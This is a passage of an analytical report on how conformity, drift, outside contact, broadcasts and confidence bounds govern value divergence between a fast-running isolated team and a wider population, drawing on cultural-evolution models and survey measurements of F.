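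With D = 0.2, the threshold is a contact share of 0.025. The table applies this threshold to groups of different sizes and shows how the same bias affects F when the mainland is evenly split.

| Group size | Outside adoptions per generation needed to undo a switch | F at one outside adoption per generation, no conformity | F at one outside adoption per generation, D = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
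| 100 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

(Own calculations. The second column assumes a mainland that unanimously holds the other view and ignores drift. The last two assume an evenly split mainland and use the large-group approximation.)

One outside adoption per generation is exactly enough to undo a switch in a group of 8/D people, which is 40 for D = 0.2 and 80 for D = 0.1. At D = 0.2, a team of ten that meets the one-migrant rule has four times the contact it needs, while a group of a thousand has one twenty-fifth.

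As contact increases, approval falls to about 75 per cent at the threshold, then collapses with any further increase. Reducing contact afterwards won't restore it, because conformity then reinforces the mainland's view.

Just above the threshold, the collapse is slow. At a contact share of 0.03 and D = 0.2, a unanimous group takes about 65 generations to fall below half, compared with 23 without conformity. In a group of a thousand, those 65 generations involve nearly 2,000 outside adoptions. If just over 500 members adopted the outside view at the same time, it would become the majority view, and conformity would then push the remaining members toward it (own calculations, ignoring drift).

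### Why is contact cheaper before a switch?

In a group of a thousand that still holds the mainland's view, with D = 0.2 and ten outside adoptions per generation, a rare local alternative loses about 21 per cent of its supporters each generation, nearly all of them because of conformity. The alternative would begin to grow only after reaching 56 per cent, when its gains from conformity would outweigh its losses to outside adoptions. In an isolated group, it would grow as soon as it passed 50 per cent.

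If the same group has already switched to the local view, ten outside adoptions per generation leave 94 per cent of it holding that view (own calculations). Overcoming conformity through contact alone takes about 25 outside adoptions per generation.

Conformity can also stop different values from spreading. A local view with an advantage of 0.05 would normally spread in an isolated group, but with D = 0.2 it shrinks unless more than 37.5 per cent of the group already holds it. Once the view is established, conformity helps to maintain it. At a contact share of 0.03, the advantage alone would keep 40 per cent of the group on the local view, while the advantage and conformity together would keep 84 per cent on an established one (own calculations for weak effects, ignoring drift).

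The D/8 threshold applies when all outsiders hold the other view. If outsiders are evenly divided, they pull the group towards an even split, but conformity preserves a local majority until m exceeds D/2, four times the first threshold (own derivation). *Model 7* includes an equivalent case in which two groups of 10,000 start with opposite views and exchange members. With D = 0.2 and 5 per cent migration, the groups remain different, with about 85 per cent of each holding its original view (own calculation of the percentage).

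If the wider population isn't fixed, contact can also make everyone converge on the same view. *Effect of population structure and stabilizing selection on quantitative genetic variation* examines a form of selection that favours whichever gene variant is more common, as weak conformity does with opinions. Different variants predominate in different populations when migration is below a critical rate, but above that rate the same variant becomes common in most of them. Several fast teams that talked mainly to one another might similarly settle on a majority view, which may differ from the mainland's.

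### Chance in a small conformist team

In a team of ten, chance can easily reverse a majority that conformity supports. If six members approve, conformity of strength D = 0.2 raises expected approval in the next generation by one percentage point, while random variation has a standard deviation of about 15 points. The majority switches to disapproval in that generation 15 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without conformity and 10 per cent at D = 1 (own calculations, for a team with no outside contact).

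Chance also makes the contact threshold less exact in small teams. At D = 1 and one outside adoption per generation, the formula predicts that support for the local view in a switched team of ten will stay at 83 per cent, and that the team will lose the view only if support falls below 67 per cent. But a team with eight supporters has an 11 per cent chance of dropping to six or fewer in a single generation (own calculation).

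In *Stability Properties of Underdominance in Finite Subdivided Populations*, Altrock, Traulsen and Reed (2011) study this problem for genes that are at a disadvantage when rare. Two connected populations can keep different variants because selection removes the rare immigrant ones. Chance disturbs this balance in finite populations, so Altrock and colleagues calculate the average time before a variant dies out.

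The same kind of calculation shows how much group size affects the survival of a local opinion. With a contact share of 0.02, slightly below the threshold for D = 0.2, a view that everyone in a team of ten holds but nobody on the mainland does lasts about 65 generations on average without conformity and about 90 with it. In a group of a thousand, it lasts about 220 generations on average without conformity and tens of thousands with it (own calculations from the large-group approximation). If members renew the view once per subjective year and the team runs a hundred times faster than the mainland, 90 generations take almost eleven calendar months.

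Growth could therefore make an accidental change permanent. A team of ten might switch by chance and then expand to a thousand, perhaps by copying its members if they are emulated minds. At D = 0.2, the contact needed to reverse the switch would rise from one outside adoption every four generations to 25 per generation. Checking the team's values before it expanded would be much easier than reversing the switch afterward (own reasoning from the threshold).

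### Newcomers who adopt the local view

In *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, Mesoudi asks how much conformity it takes to keep groups different when people move between them. The main simulations use five groups of equal size and five variants. At the start, everyone in a group has the same variant and each group has a different one, so F is 1.

In each time step, a fraction m of people leave their groups and move at random into the vacant places. Everyone, including the newcomers, then consults n members of their current group. The parameter a measures how strongly they favour the most common variant among those they consult. When there are two variants and n = 3, a equals D.

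Without conformity, F falls to zero within about 300 steps at m = 0.01, 30 steps at m = 0.1 and 10 steps at m = 0.3. The table shows where F settles when people conform and consult five others.

| Migration rate (m) | Conformity (a) | Steady F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | about 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | about 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | about 0.35 |

At m = 0.3, even full conformity does not preserve all the differences between groups. If people consult only three others at that rate, no level of conformity preserves any difference. Above m = 0.5, even full conformity fails to preserve differences in the simulations where people consult three or seven others.

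The groups begin completely different, so these results show whether conformity can preserve existing differences. The model also omits drift, which would keep F above zero in a small team even without conformity.

A local variant is easier to protect in this model because the migrants also disagree with each other. At m = 0.01, when people consult five others, preserving a local view against a unanimous mainland would take an a of about 0.05 (own calculation). In Mesoudi's simulations, an a of 0.02 is enough to preserve some difference because a local variant only has to remain the most common of five variants.

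In Mesoudi's simulation, a group of cooperators receives newcomers from a mainland where nobody cooperates, and they arrive faster when the group is doing better than the mainland. With a maximum migration rate (m) of 0.1 and five people consulted, cooperation survives when the strength of conformity (a) is about 0.4, but not when it is 0.3. Weak conformity speeds up the collapse. Cooperation takes several thousand steps to disappear when a is 0, but about 100 when a is 0.1, because conformity favours non-cooperation once cooperators are in the minority.

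People who consult more of those around them identify the majority more reliably. Against a unanimous mainland, consulting five people instead of three raises the threshold from D/8 to about D/5. If members can see everyone's opinion and always follow the majority, a switch survives until half of all copying is from outsiders (own calculations). For a team of ten, that is five outside adoptions per generation, compared with 1.1 if full conformists consult only three people. A small team could easily be in the first situation, since its members can learn everyone's opinion in one meeting.

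Newcomers conform too, so they may give up their views before anyone else adopts them. Suppose one visitor joins nine people who all hold the local view, and all ten then update their views by each consulting three members of the team. The chance that nobody holds the visitor's original view afterwards is 35 per cent without conformity, 41 per cent with D = 0.2 and 75 per cent with D = 1 (own calculations).

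Visitors have more influence if they arrive together. The table shows how many people hold the outside view, on average, after one such round.

| Visitors in a team of ten | No conformity | D = 0.2 | D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.5 |

(Own calculations. The visitors count among the ten, and all the other members hold the local view.)

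Among full conformists, four visitors who come together leave an average of 3.5 people holding the outside view, while four who come one at a time leave an average of 0.3 each. Without conformity, the timing of the visits does not affect the average number of people left holding that view. Visitors can also resist adopting the team's view by talking mainly to each other. In Mesoudi's model, conformity has less effect when people consult only those who already share their view.

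A team member who adopts an outsider's view may drop it under pressure to conform the next time they consult their teammates. An outsider who stays outside the team doesn't face that pressure and can offer the same view again in the next generation.

### How conformist are people?

Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, argue that unbiased copying cannot explain why neighbouring cultures stay different. In their example, 95 per cent of people learn the proper bride price from their own community and 5 per cent from the neighbouring one. They say the difference between the communities shrinks by 5 per cent per generation. If both communities learn from each other this way, it shrinks by 10 per cent per generation and halves in less than seven generations (own calculation).

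They then simulated whether natural selection would make people conformist. The simulated people lived in groups in changing environments, where one of two behaviours was better at any given time. They could try to learn the better behaviour themselves, with some errors, or copy others with an inherited degree of conformity. After up to 300,000 generations, D was close to 1 at every migration rate from 0.01 to 0.45. In these simulations, a common behaviour tends to be a good one, because individual learning and better survival both make good behaviours more common. We can't assume the same of a team's majority view on a moral question.

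Experiments on how people copy have produced mixed results. *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* reports a study in which people could write or draw on cards after seeing other people's. They did not copy the majority more often than its share would predict, which corresponds to a D of about zero. However, they slightly preferred writing to drawing. The paper predicts that this preference alone would eventually raise the share of written cards to about 80 per cent if each group saw cards from the one before. A group can therefore become quite uniform without conformist bias.

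Other experiments have found conformity in adults, and it seems to develop with age in children. In one study, three- and four-year-olds went against the majority unless it was unanimous, while seven-year-olds conformed strongly. Because the evidence varies this much, any single value of D for a team would be a guess.

Henrich and Boyd also consider explanations other than conformity. Different solutions to the same problem can each be hard to abandon. Chinese and European shipbuilders kept their own hull designs even after repeated contact, because each design depended on skills and materials its builders already had. A fast team could likewise keep its own concepts or working methods because everything else it had built depended on them.

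### Shared biases and enforced norms

Conformity may preserve differences less well than these models suggest, because people perceive and remember some views more accurately than others. Morgan and Thompson's *Biased transformation erases traditions sustained by conformist transmission* (2020) models people who estimate the majority's size from a limited number of observations. If everyone's estimates lean slightly in the same direction, conformity preserves traditions less well, and often not at all.

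Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, extend this result to values that vary by degree. Everyone in their model combines what they observe with the same prior belief, which makes them expect some values more than others. Conformity makes members of a group more alike but cannot hold the group's average in place, so the average gradually moves to the value the prior makes most likely. If people also copy more successful people, the average settles between that value and the one that works best locally.

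Emulated people would presumably share most biases of this kind with ordinary people, which could limit how far their values diverged. But a fast team would go through many more rounds of copying in a calendar year, so it could reach the value that the biases favour long before the mainland did, and the two would differ until the mainland caught up (own reasoning).

Lasting differences return in Manning and colleagues' model when groups reinforce their own norms through punishment or reward. Among the Ache of Paraguay, for example, teenage boys who join a hunt receive an adult's share of the meat, while those who stay behind may get nothing. The model concerns behaviours that mark group membership. Members do best if their behaviour is typical of their own group and unusual in others, and people copy those who do well.

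Groups in these simulations move apart even if they start out similar. Where each one settles depends on where it began relative to the others. One group moves past the value favoured by the prior as it gets further from its neighbour. The differences last indefinitely unless the shared bias is strong enough to pull all the groups together. More groups and a weaker bias both make lasting differences more likely.

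Conformity alone gives a fast team no reason to prefer a view because outsiders reject it. Under norm reinforcement, members gain status by showing that they belong to the team. Learning what outsiders think then also helps them be different, so more contact could widen the gap. Manning and colleagues' results apply only to markers of membership, but the researchers point out that any visible behaviour could become a marker. A team's position on a moral question could become one if members began to treat it as a sign of loyalty.

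### Going against the majority

Anticonformists adopt the majority view less often than they would by copying people at random. In the three-model rule, D is then negative and approval moves towards 50 per cent. Anticonformity therefore keeps a team closer to the mainland on a question that divides the mainland evenly. In a group of ten with one outside adoption per generation, a D of −0.2 lowers F from 0.33 to 0.25 (own calculation from the large-group approximation).

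On other questions, anticonformity causes divergence. If 90 per cent of the mainland approves of something, the same team settles at about 74 per cent approval (my calculation, ignoring drift). A team whose members were chosen for their independence of mind might therefore give unpopular views more support than they have outside.

Anticonformity can also keep opinion from settling. Denton, Ram and colleagues (2020) found in *Cultural evolution of conformity and anticonformity* that when members consult more than three people, strong anticonformity can produce repeating cycles or chaos. In an extreme case, everyone sees the whole team's opinions and adopts the less common one, so the majority view reverses every generation. A fast team could go through many reversals in one calendar year, so outsiders who checked its views only occasionally might see a trend where there was none.

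The same analysis found that conformity does not always preserve differences between groups that exchange members. The D/8 threshold therefore applies only to the three-model rule and a fixed mainland. When people can consult more others, the strength of conformity can vary with the size of the majority. People might even conform to a narrow majority and go against a large one.

With more than two possible answers, conformity favours the most common one even if it lacks a majority. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* shows that when people consult three others, every answer except the one most common at the start eventually disappears. If two answers start out tied for most common, both survive in equal shares. Under anticonformity, all the answers present at the start become equally common.

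When values vary by degree, conformity can be defined in more than one way. Many models assume that people move towards the group's average. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, point out that nobody may hold the average opinion. If half of a population is at each end of a scale, the average is in the middle, where there is no one to copy. They instead define conformity as a preference for clusters of common opinions. Under many conditions, their definition fits data on human decisions better than averaging does.

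*Conformity to continuous and discrete ordinal traits* (Heinrich Mora, Denton and colleagues, 2024) also studies values that have an order, such as how much to cooperate. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *New study offers insights into how populations conform*, populations rarely converge on a single value unless people copy perfectly, conformity can preserve a range of opinions, and anticonformity can increase polarisation. Anticonformity has the opposite effect under the three-model rule.

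Conformity changes how outside contact would affect a team when outsiders are divided on a question. Suppose half the people outside rate the weight owed to future generations at 20 out of 100, and the other half rate it at 80. A team that averaged what it heard would settle near 50, which nobody outside believes. A team that conformed to a cluster of similar views could settle near 20 or near 80, where it would agree with half the people outside but be about 30 points from the overall average.

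## When does contact stop having any effect?

The calculations so far count the outside views that members adopt, but in practice people can only arrange which views members hear. *Opinion dynamics* describes an experiment around the 2020 American presidential election in which researchers changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram. For three months, users saw less from sources that shared their politics, but their attitudes did not become less polarised.

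### From hearing to adopting

Suppose a fraction m of the views a member hears on some question comes from outsiders, and the rest comes from teammates. If the member gives an outsider's view a weight of w relative to a teammate's, then

effective contact share = wm/(wm + 1 − m)

When w is 1, members copy outsiders in proportion to how much they hear from them, so the effective share is m. The table shows what happens in a team of ten when a fifth of what members hear comes from outsiders (m = 0.2).

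| Weight of an outsider's view (w) | Effective contact share | Outside adoptions per generation | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.03 |

(Own calculations.)

The first team hears as much from outside as the other two but adopts from outsiders less than once per generation. To reach once per generation, it would have to get 31 per cent of its views from outsiders. A team that gives outsiders a weight of 4 needs 3 per cent, and one that gives them a weight of 0.01 needs 92 per cent (own calculations). If the weight w is zero, no amount of exposure is enough.

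Group loyalty can lower w. According to *Is there negative social influence?* (2014), some experiments found that people felt pressure to conform only to members of their own group. The team's speed could lower w further. If the team runs a hundred times faster than the mainland, an outsider who takes a month's holiday misses eight subjective years of its discussions. Members may then dismiss the outsider's objections as out of date, even on moral questions where the missed discussions make no difference (own reasoning).

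Prestige and expertise raise w. Robert Axelrod (1995), in *Potential Extensions of Axelrod's Culture Model*, notes that low-status groups are more likely to adopt things from high-status groups than the other way round. A fast team that outperforms everyone else may come to see itself as the high-status group. In an experiment by Chacoma and Zanette, described in *Opinion dynamics*, people who saw someone else's opinion most often kept their own, and the difference in confidence between the two people determined whether they changed it. An outsider with authority over the team, such as a funder, may get its members to comply without changing their minds.

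An outside view may also become more persuasive once one teammate holds it. Solomon Asch's conformity experiments showed that a single dissenter can greatly reduce a majority's influence.

### When people copy only those like themselves

So far w has been constant, however far apart the team and the outsiders are. In many models influence depends on similarity, so it weakens as the gap grows.

Axelrod published the best-known of these in 1997. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* describes a grid of people who each have a list of cultural features, such as language, religion and style of dress, with several options for each. At every step, a random person meets a random neighbour and may copy one of the features on which they differ. The chance of copying equals the share of features they already have in common, so it is 80 per cent for two people who agree on four features out of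 five and zero for two who agree on none. Change stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different.

People in this model can only become more alike, but the population often ends up divided. On a grid of a hundred people with ten options per feature, Axelrod found an average of 3.2 separate cultures when there were five features, and only one when there were ten or fifteen. *Model 10*, a later lesson of the same tutorial as *Model 1*, repeats the simulation and gets 4.8 and one respectively. More features reduce division because two random people are more likely to share at least one. The chance is 41 per cent with five features and 79 per cent with fifteen (own calculations). A team that keeps up with outside music, sport and jokes may therefore remain easier to influence on serious matters than one that follows only outside research.

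Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues (2003) found in *Global culture* that rare random changes in people's features eventually merge the separate cultures into one. Two neighbours with nothing in common may come to share a feature by accident, and they can then start to influence each other. If changes are too frequent for copying to absorb, the population stays disordered and keeps shifting. The dividing line is about one change per N ln N encounters, where N is the number of people. That is one in 23 for a group of ten and one in 92,000 for a population of 10,000 (own calculations from their large-group formula). Klemm and colleagues got the same pattern when people copied others regardless of similarity. The refusal to copy dissimilar people therefore doesn't keep cultures apart for good when there is random change.

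A team could still stay apart from the mainland for a long time. Suppose the two differ on all ten of their features, and one member then happens to adopt the mainland's version of one. If a tenth of that member's encounters are with outsiders, an outsider changes a second feature in 1 per cent of encounters, because the member and the outsider share only one feature in ten. A teammate, who shares nine in ten, changes the first one back in 81 per cent (own calculation).

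### When people can drop their contacts

People in Axelrod's model keep the same neighbours forever, but real people can stop talking to those they have nothing in common with. *Homophily, Cultural Drift and the Co-Evolution of Cultural Groups* (Centola, González-Avella and colleagues, 2007) adds this to the model. Anyone who meets a contact with no shared features drops them and picks a new contact at random.

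One simulation modeled 1,024 people, each with three cultural features and a hundred options per feature. When contacts were fixed, rare random changes merged all the cultures into one, as Klemm and colleagues had found. When people could change contacts, the population split into separate groups, and the same random changes did not reunite them. Each group's culture continued to change, but its membership stayed the same.

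The groups last because people make new contacts only after dropping old ones. To drop a groupmate, a member would have to go from sharing every feature with them to sharing none before copying restored any. For 10,000 people with ten features, Centola and colleagues put the chance of this at less than one in 10^40.

Freedom to change contacts sometimes keeps people in a single culture. With 10,000 people and ten features, it did so at between about 60 and 1,000 options per feature, a range in which fixed contacts led to several cultures, because people who could move found others with whom they still shared something. Lasting separate groups appeared only between about 1,000 and 20,000 options, and above that many people never found a compatible contact. Most moral questions have far fewer recognised answers, so these numbers don't apply directly to a team. But a team that invents its own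 concepts adds options that no outsider holds, and its members can always talk to each other instead of to outsiders.

Separate cultures are also harder to merge when each person responds to several others at once. *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (2011) reports that this makes diversity much more robust than in Axelrod's model, and concludes that groups may preserve their differences by discouraging experiments and innovation.

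### Views too far away to consider

Bounded-confidence models apply the same idea to values that vary by degree. Each person has a confidence bound and ignores any view further than that from their own. *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (Hegselmann, 2014) describes a version in which people repeatedly move to the average of all views within their bound, including their own.

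Under this rule, contact that starts too late has no effect. In the earlier example, circumstances push the team's average up by half a point per generation on a 100-point scale. If members ignore views more than 20 points from their own, a completely isolated team reaches that limit after 40 generations. At one generation per subjective year and a hundredfold speed-up, that is just under five calendar months.

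The table compares three contact schedules for such a team over one calendar year (a hundred generations). All three average a 5 per cent contact share.

| Contact share | Final gap if members consider all outside views | Final gap if they ignore views more than 20 points away |
|---|---|---|
| 5% all year | 10 points | 10 points |
| None for six months, then 10% | 5 points | 50 points |
| 10% for six months, then none | 30 points | 30 points |

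(Own calculations. The team starts at the mainland's average of 50, and all outsiders hold that average view.)

If members consider every outside view, late contact works best because its effect is the most recent. If they have a confidence bound, meaning they ignore views too far from their own, late contact has no effect because the gap has already reached 25 points by the time contact begins. Early contact is not enough either, since the team moves away again once contact ends.

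Even continuous contact keeps the gap within the limit only if there is enough of it, here a contact share of at least 2.5 per cent. At 2 per cent, the team drifts out of range after 80 generations, and the same amount of contact then no longer has any effect (own calculations).

The deadline is less strict if outsiders disagree among themselves. Some will hold views close enough to the team's to influence it, and they could draw it back in steps. A team that has already diverged might therefore benefit more from contact with outsiders who partly agree with it than with typical outsiders.

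Giving outsiders more weight can make them win over fewer people in these models. Hegselmann simulated fifty ordinary people and a charismatic leader whose opinion never changed and counted as several people's. For some confidence bounds, as the leader's weight increased, the leader won over nobody, then suddenly everyone, then fewer people. Each result came from a single run with evenly spaced starting opinions, so the exact pattern may not generalize.

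Giving an outsider more weight can leave them with fewer followers. Suppose two team members hold views at 50 and 65, an outsider stays at 80, and each member repeatedly moves to the average of all views within 16 points of their own. At first, only the member at 65 is close enough to be influenced by the outsider. If the outsider counts as one voice, the two members keep influencing each other and both gradually move to 80. If the outsider counts as ten, the member at 65 moves to 76 in the first round, while the other reaches only 57.5. The members are then too far apart to influence each other, and the second never moves again (own calculation). A prestigious adviser could similarly win over one member so completely that the others stop listening to both.

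Experiments give conflicting evidence on whether people have confidence bounds. Chacoma and Zanette found that the distance between opinions barely affected how people responded, which is evidence against them. *Opinion dynamics* also describes an experiment by Balietti and colleagues on wealth redistribution, in which people were more likely to move towards a peer to whom they felt close. Extended discussions narrowed the gap between opinions, but short texts did not, so long conversations may influence people whom short messages don't.

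Groups can also separate without a sharp cut-off. *How subcultures emerge* (Tureček, Kozák and Slavík, 2023) simulates people who prefer role models similar to themselves but may choose anyone. Each learner ends up near the midpoint between their own position and the role model's, with some random variation. The population can split into stable clusters if that variation grows with the distance between the two, but it remains a single cluster if learners vary widely even when they are close to their role models. A team with very original members might therefore stay connected to outsiders, because some members would end up between the two groups by chance.

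### Can broadcasts replace conversation?

The easiest way to give a fast team more exposure is to send every member the same material, such as a daily news digest. Axelrod suggested adding broadcasts to the model by letting some of each person's encounters be with a fixed message. When researchers tried this, a strong message often increased diversity, which surprised them.

In *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence*, González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci (2005) simulated 2,500 people, each with ten cultural features and 35 options for each feature. Without a mass media message, the population settled on one culture. When people turned to the message in less than about 5 per cent of encounters, everyone adopted the message's culture. Above that level, the population broke into several cultures, and the number rose as people turned to the message more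 often.

The message has no direct effect on people who share nothing with it. If there are k features with q options each, a fraction (1 − 1/q)^k of a random population starts out this way, which is 75 per cent in this simulation (own calculation). The message can reach these people only through neighbours who have adopted part of it and still have something else in common with them. A weak message leaves time for this, but a strong one converts the receptive people so quickly that they soon have nothing in common with the rest.

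Peres and Fontanari (2011), in *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained*, argue that the result is less puzzling than it looks. In their model, each person had five features with five options each, so 33 per cent of people started with nothing in common with the message. When people listened only to the message, that third never changed. When people also listened to one another, more of them ended up agreeing with the message. In every simulation, the group that had adopted the message outnumbered all the others combined. The extra diversity consisted of many groups of about three people each.

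The 5 per cent threshold may not be general. Peres and Fontanari found in an earlier paper, *Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model* (2009), that even an extremely weak message breaks up a uniform culture if the population is large enough. But in a population that would be divided anyway, *Information Feedback and Mass Media Effects in Cultural Dynamics* (González-Avella, Cosenza and colleagues, 2007) found that weak messages reduce the number of cultures, and that messages reflecting local opinion unite people more effectively than one that is the same for everybody. In *Revisiting the effect of external fields in Axelrod's model of social dynamics* (2012), a uniform message reduced the number of cultures but never to one, however strong it was.

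These simulations start with random cultures, whereas a new team would share most of its culture with the mainland. A broadcast could therefore influence most of its members at first, but a digest that works in the first month might fail later in the year.

The content of a broadcast matters as well. In *Induced cultural globalization by an external vector field* (2008), Rodríguez, del Castillo-Mussot and Vázquez modelled a message that always has something in common with everyone. If people trusted it enough, the whole population adopted it. Below that level of trust, the population became more uniform in opposition to the message, an effect they call negative publicity.

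### Does contact ever push people apart?

Axelrod observed that people from very different cultures may exaggerate their differences when they meet, and suggested a version of his model in which the chance of moving apart grows with cultural distance. Many later models include such repulsion, usually only when the difference exceeds some threshold. *Mass media and repulsive interactions in continuous-opinion dynamics* (2010) adds it to a bounded-confidence model by letting some pairs of people move apart instead of together. In that model, the number of people who adopt a repeated outside message depends on how often it arrives as well as on the confidence bound.

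Late contact would do harm, rather than just have no effect, if distant outside views repelled the team's members. If views more than 20 points away repelled members as strongly as closer views attracted them, the team that has no contact for six months and then a contact share of 10 per cent would reach the end of the scale within seven generations after contact begins. If its members ignored those distant views, it would take fifty generations (own calculation).

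The evidence for repulsion is weak. Since the 1950s, researchers have reported "boomerang" effects, in which trying to persuade people moves them the other way. In a field experiment on Twitter by Bail and colleagues, automated accounts showed people posts from the opposing political side, and conservatives' views became more extreme. But *Is there negative social influence?* points out that many early experiments showed people the opinions of their own group and another group together. People who moved away from the other group may only have been moving towards more extreme members of their own.

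*Opinion dynamics* describes a later experiment in which Takács and colleagues tested whether people move away from a view because it is distant from theirs or because they dislike the person who holds it. They found no reliable effect of either, and people moved towards the other opinion more often than away from it. A follow-up by Keijzer and colleagues found weak signs that people move away, but only when they disagreed strongly and also differed in ideology. A fast team that had come to see itself as a separate camp might meet both conditions.

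Groups can also move apart without any repulsion. An experiment by Mäs and Flache showed that exchanging arguments can polarise people if they mainly hear arguments for the side they already favour. Hobolt and colleagues arranged video discussions about immigration policy in Britain. People in politically like-minded groups became more extreme in their opinions and more hostile to the other side, while people in mixed groups became less hostile. A team whose members talk mostly to each other resembles the like-minded groups.

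## What do measured groups show?

Most measurements of cultural divergence compare whole societies, because large surveys already record their values. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath used the World Values Survey to calculate F between neighbouring countries. The average was about 0.08, compared with about 0.005 for genes. If the combined population of two equally large countries is evenly divided on a question, an F of 0.08 means that about 64 per cent of people approve in one country and 36 per cent in the other (own calculation).

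### Measured values of F

In 2013, Robert Ross, Simon Greenhill and Quentin Atkinson found a similar value, about 0.09, when they compared some 700 versions of the folktale "The kind and the unkind girls" from 31 European populations. In the version summarised in Scientific American's *Genes Mix Faster Than Folk Tales*, a kind sister receives gold and a haughty one receives a box of snakes. Other versions replace the sisters with cousins, brothers, or a daughter and a servant. Versions differed more the further apart people lived, and distance affected the tale about as much as it affected genes. Language boundaries added to the difference, and they affected the tale much more strongly than they affected genes. Hans-Jörg Uther, a folklorist, doubted that researchers should compare versions without considering their history and how people performed them.

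Surveys and folktales cover populations of millions. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, studied smaller neighbouring societies. They asked 759 herders in northern Kenya about 49 norms, on subjects such as raiding, punishment and family life. The herders belonged to four ethnic groups of 60,000 to a million people. F was 0.087 to 0.215 for pairs of ethnic groups, but only 0.002 to 0.058 for pairs of clans or territorial sections within a group. For comparison, the largest genetic F among 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was 0.002.

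Ethnic groups that share a country can differ much less than this. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (*Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, 2015) analysed surveys of values from 76 countries, with an average of 294 questions per country. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation within a country was between its ethnic groups. Variation between countries was about five times as large. Even so, ethnicity helped predict answers to 43 per cent of the questions, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. Likewise, an observer could find many statistically significant differences between a team and the mainland even if most of the variation was within each.

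The table converts these values of F into the gap in approval between two groups of equal size, assuming half of all their members approve. The gap is then the square root of F.

| Groups compared | What researchers measured | F | Equivalent gap in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring countries | Survey answers | 0.08 | 28 points |
| 31 European populations | Versions of a folktale | 0.09 | 30 points |
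| Kenyan ethnic groups | 49 norms | 0.087–0.215 | 29–46 points |
| Kenyan clans and territorial sections | 49 norms | 0.002–0.058 | 4–24 points |
| Ethnic groups within one country | Survey answers | 0.01–0.02 | 10–14 points |

(The last column is the report's own calculation.)

Traits differ widely, which an average doesn't show. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* cites a study in which F ranged from 0.008 for some attitudes to 0.612 for others. A team could therefore stay close to the mainland on most questions but differ greatly on a few.

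### Could drift and contact alone produce these values?

If countries differed only because of drift, an F of 0.08 would imply about three to six outside adoptions per generation, depending on whether F compares two countries or many (own calculation from the short formula). That is far too few for a country of ten million people, because it would mean that fewer than one in a million acts of copying involved a foreigner.

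Actual contact is much greater. About 13 per cent of people living in Britain in 2015 were born abroad, as were close to 30 per cent in Switzerland and Australia. If people in a country of ten million did 13 per cent of their copying from outsiders, and everyone were equally influential, F would be practically zero. For drift to produce an F of 0.08 at that level of contact, the effective N would have to be between 17 and 35 (own calculations).

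A few broadcasters, teachers and politicians influence millions of people, so a country's effective N may be far below its population. But it is hard to believe that a few dozen people set a whole country's values. Laws, schools, wealth and pressure to conform probably maintain most of the differences between countries. The neutral rule therefore explains little about why large societies differ. A fast team with its own institutions could also diverge more than the rule predicts.

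A comparison with genes supports this conclusion. Migrants carry both genes and ideas across borders, yet neighbouring countries differ more than ten times as much in culture as in genes. Migrants can adopt local customs but can't exchange their genes for local ones. In *Scientific American*'s report, the biologist Mark Pagel concludes that cultural groups "can absorb genetic immigrants without absorbing their cultures".

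The one-migrant rule permits about as much difference as the surveys find between neighbouring countries. On a question that divides the mainland evenly, a team of ten with one outside adoption per generation has a standard deviation of 30 points around the mainland's share, while the gap between neighbouring countries is 28 points. People in neighbouring countries can usually understand one another, but few would let the other country decide moral questions for them. A team of ten cannot be expected to differ as little as ethnic groups within a country, which are 10 to 14 points apart, because even ten randomly chosen outsiders would have a standard deviation of 16 points.

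Greater contact around the world has not made all values more alike. Scimex's *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* describes an analysis of World Values Survey answers from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries. Over forty years, values became more similar within regions but more different globally, as rich Western countries moved away from the rest. Pakistan and Australia, for example, once disapproved similarly of divorce and disobedient children. Travel and communication became much easier during the same decades. The survey cannot show what would have happened without the extra contact, but whatever drove the countries apart was stronger than the contact's effect.

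### The argument over what F can show

A high F does not prove that a boundary separates two groups. Ross and Atkinson (2016), in *Cultural differentiation does not entail group-level structure*, point out that culture can change gradually across a landscape, as genes often do. Suppose approval of some practice rises steadily from 20 per cent at one end of a country to 80 per cent at the other. If we cut the country in half, approval is almost the same just either side of the line, but it averages 35 per cent in one half and 65 per cent in the other, which gives an F of 0.09 (own calculation).

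Among the Kenyan groups, difference in norms (F) had a correlation of 0.93 with geographic distance. We would expect this if contact limits divergence, but neighbours also share a climate, pastures and markets, which could make their norms similar too. The correlation was lower, at 0.63, for norms about raiding.

Researchers also disagree about how much a given F matters. Handley and Mathew asked the herders about 16 situations in which someone could help or harm a stranger. When F between two groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a herder would endorse cooperation almost halved. They concluded that competition between cultural groups had shaped norms of cooperation. In one exception, the Rendille endorsed cooperation with the Samburu, a stronger group on whom they depend, more often than with another Rendille clan, with which they had more in common.

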